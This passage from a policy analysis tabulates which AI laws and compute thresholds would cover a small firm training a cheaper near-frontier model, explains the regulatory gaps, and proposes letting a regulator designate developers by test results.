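| EU bans and high-risk duties | Only if the firm or its customers use the model for a listed purpose |
| EU presumption of systemic risk (10²⁵ FLOP) | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: precursor traits | Yes, if the model has one of the six |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause (10²⁵ operations) | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No |
| SB 315's audits | No, because the firm is not a large frontier developer |
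| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger ($1 billion in research spending) | No |

Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a hybrid trigger, which would cover a company that has trained one model with 10²⁶ FLOP or spent $100 million on the compute for it, but this would not cover the firm either.

The compute rules that reach the firm do so only because the frontier model was so large. If the frontier model had taken only 9 × 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that would be 9 × 10²⁴, and neither the EU's presumption nor the American pause would apply automatically. Only two kinds of rule in the table could then reach the firm: the rules on uses and the ban on precursor traits. The rules on uses would require it to test the model for dangerous abilities or guard the weights only if someone used the model for a listed purpose. The ban would apply in principle, but officials would first have to find out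 that the model has one of the traits.

The firm may not stay small for long, because a model that good would attract customers and investors. If the firm then planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year, Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover it at once. SB 53 could take a year longer to apply, because its revenue test uses the previous year's figures, and the firm would also have to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. In the meantime the firm could publish the model's weights, after which regulating the firm would no longer control the model.

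A legislature could close part of this gap by letting a regulator designate any developer whose model matches those of covered companies on a fixed set of tests. The European Commission already has a comparable power over individual models. The regulator could test a model as soon as the public can use it. To act before release, it would need the developer's own test results, so the law would have to extend that one reporting duty to companies below the revenue limit.
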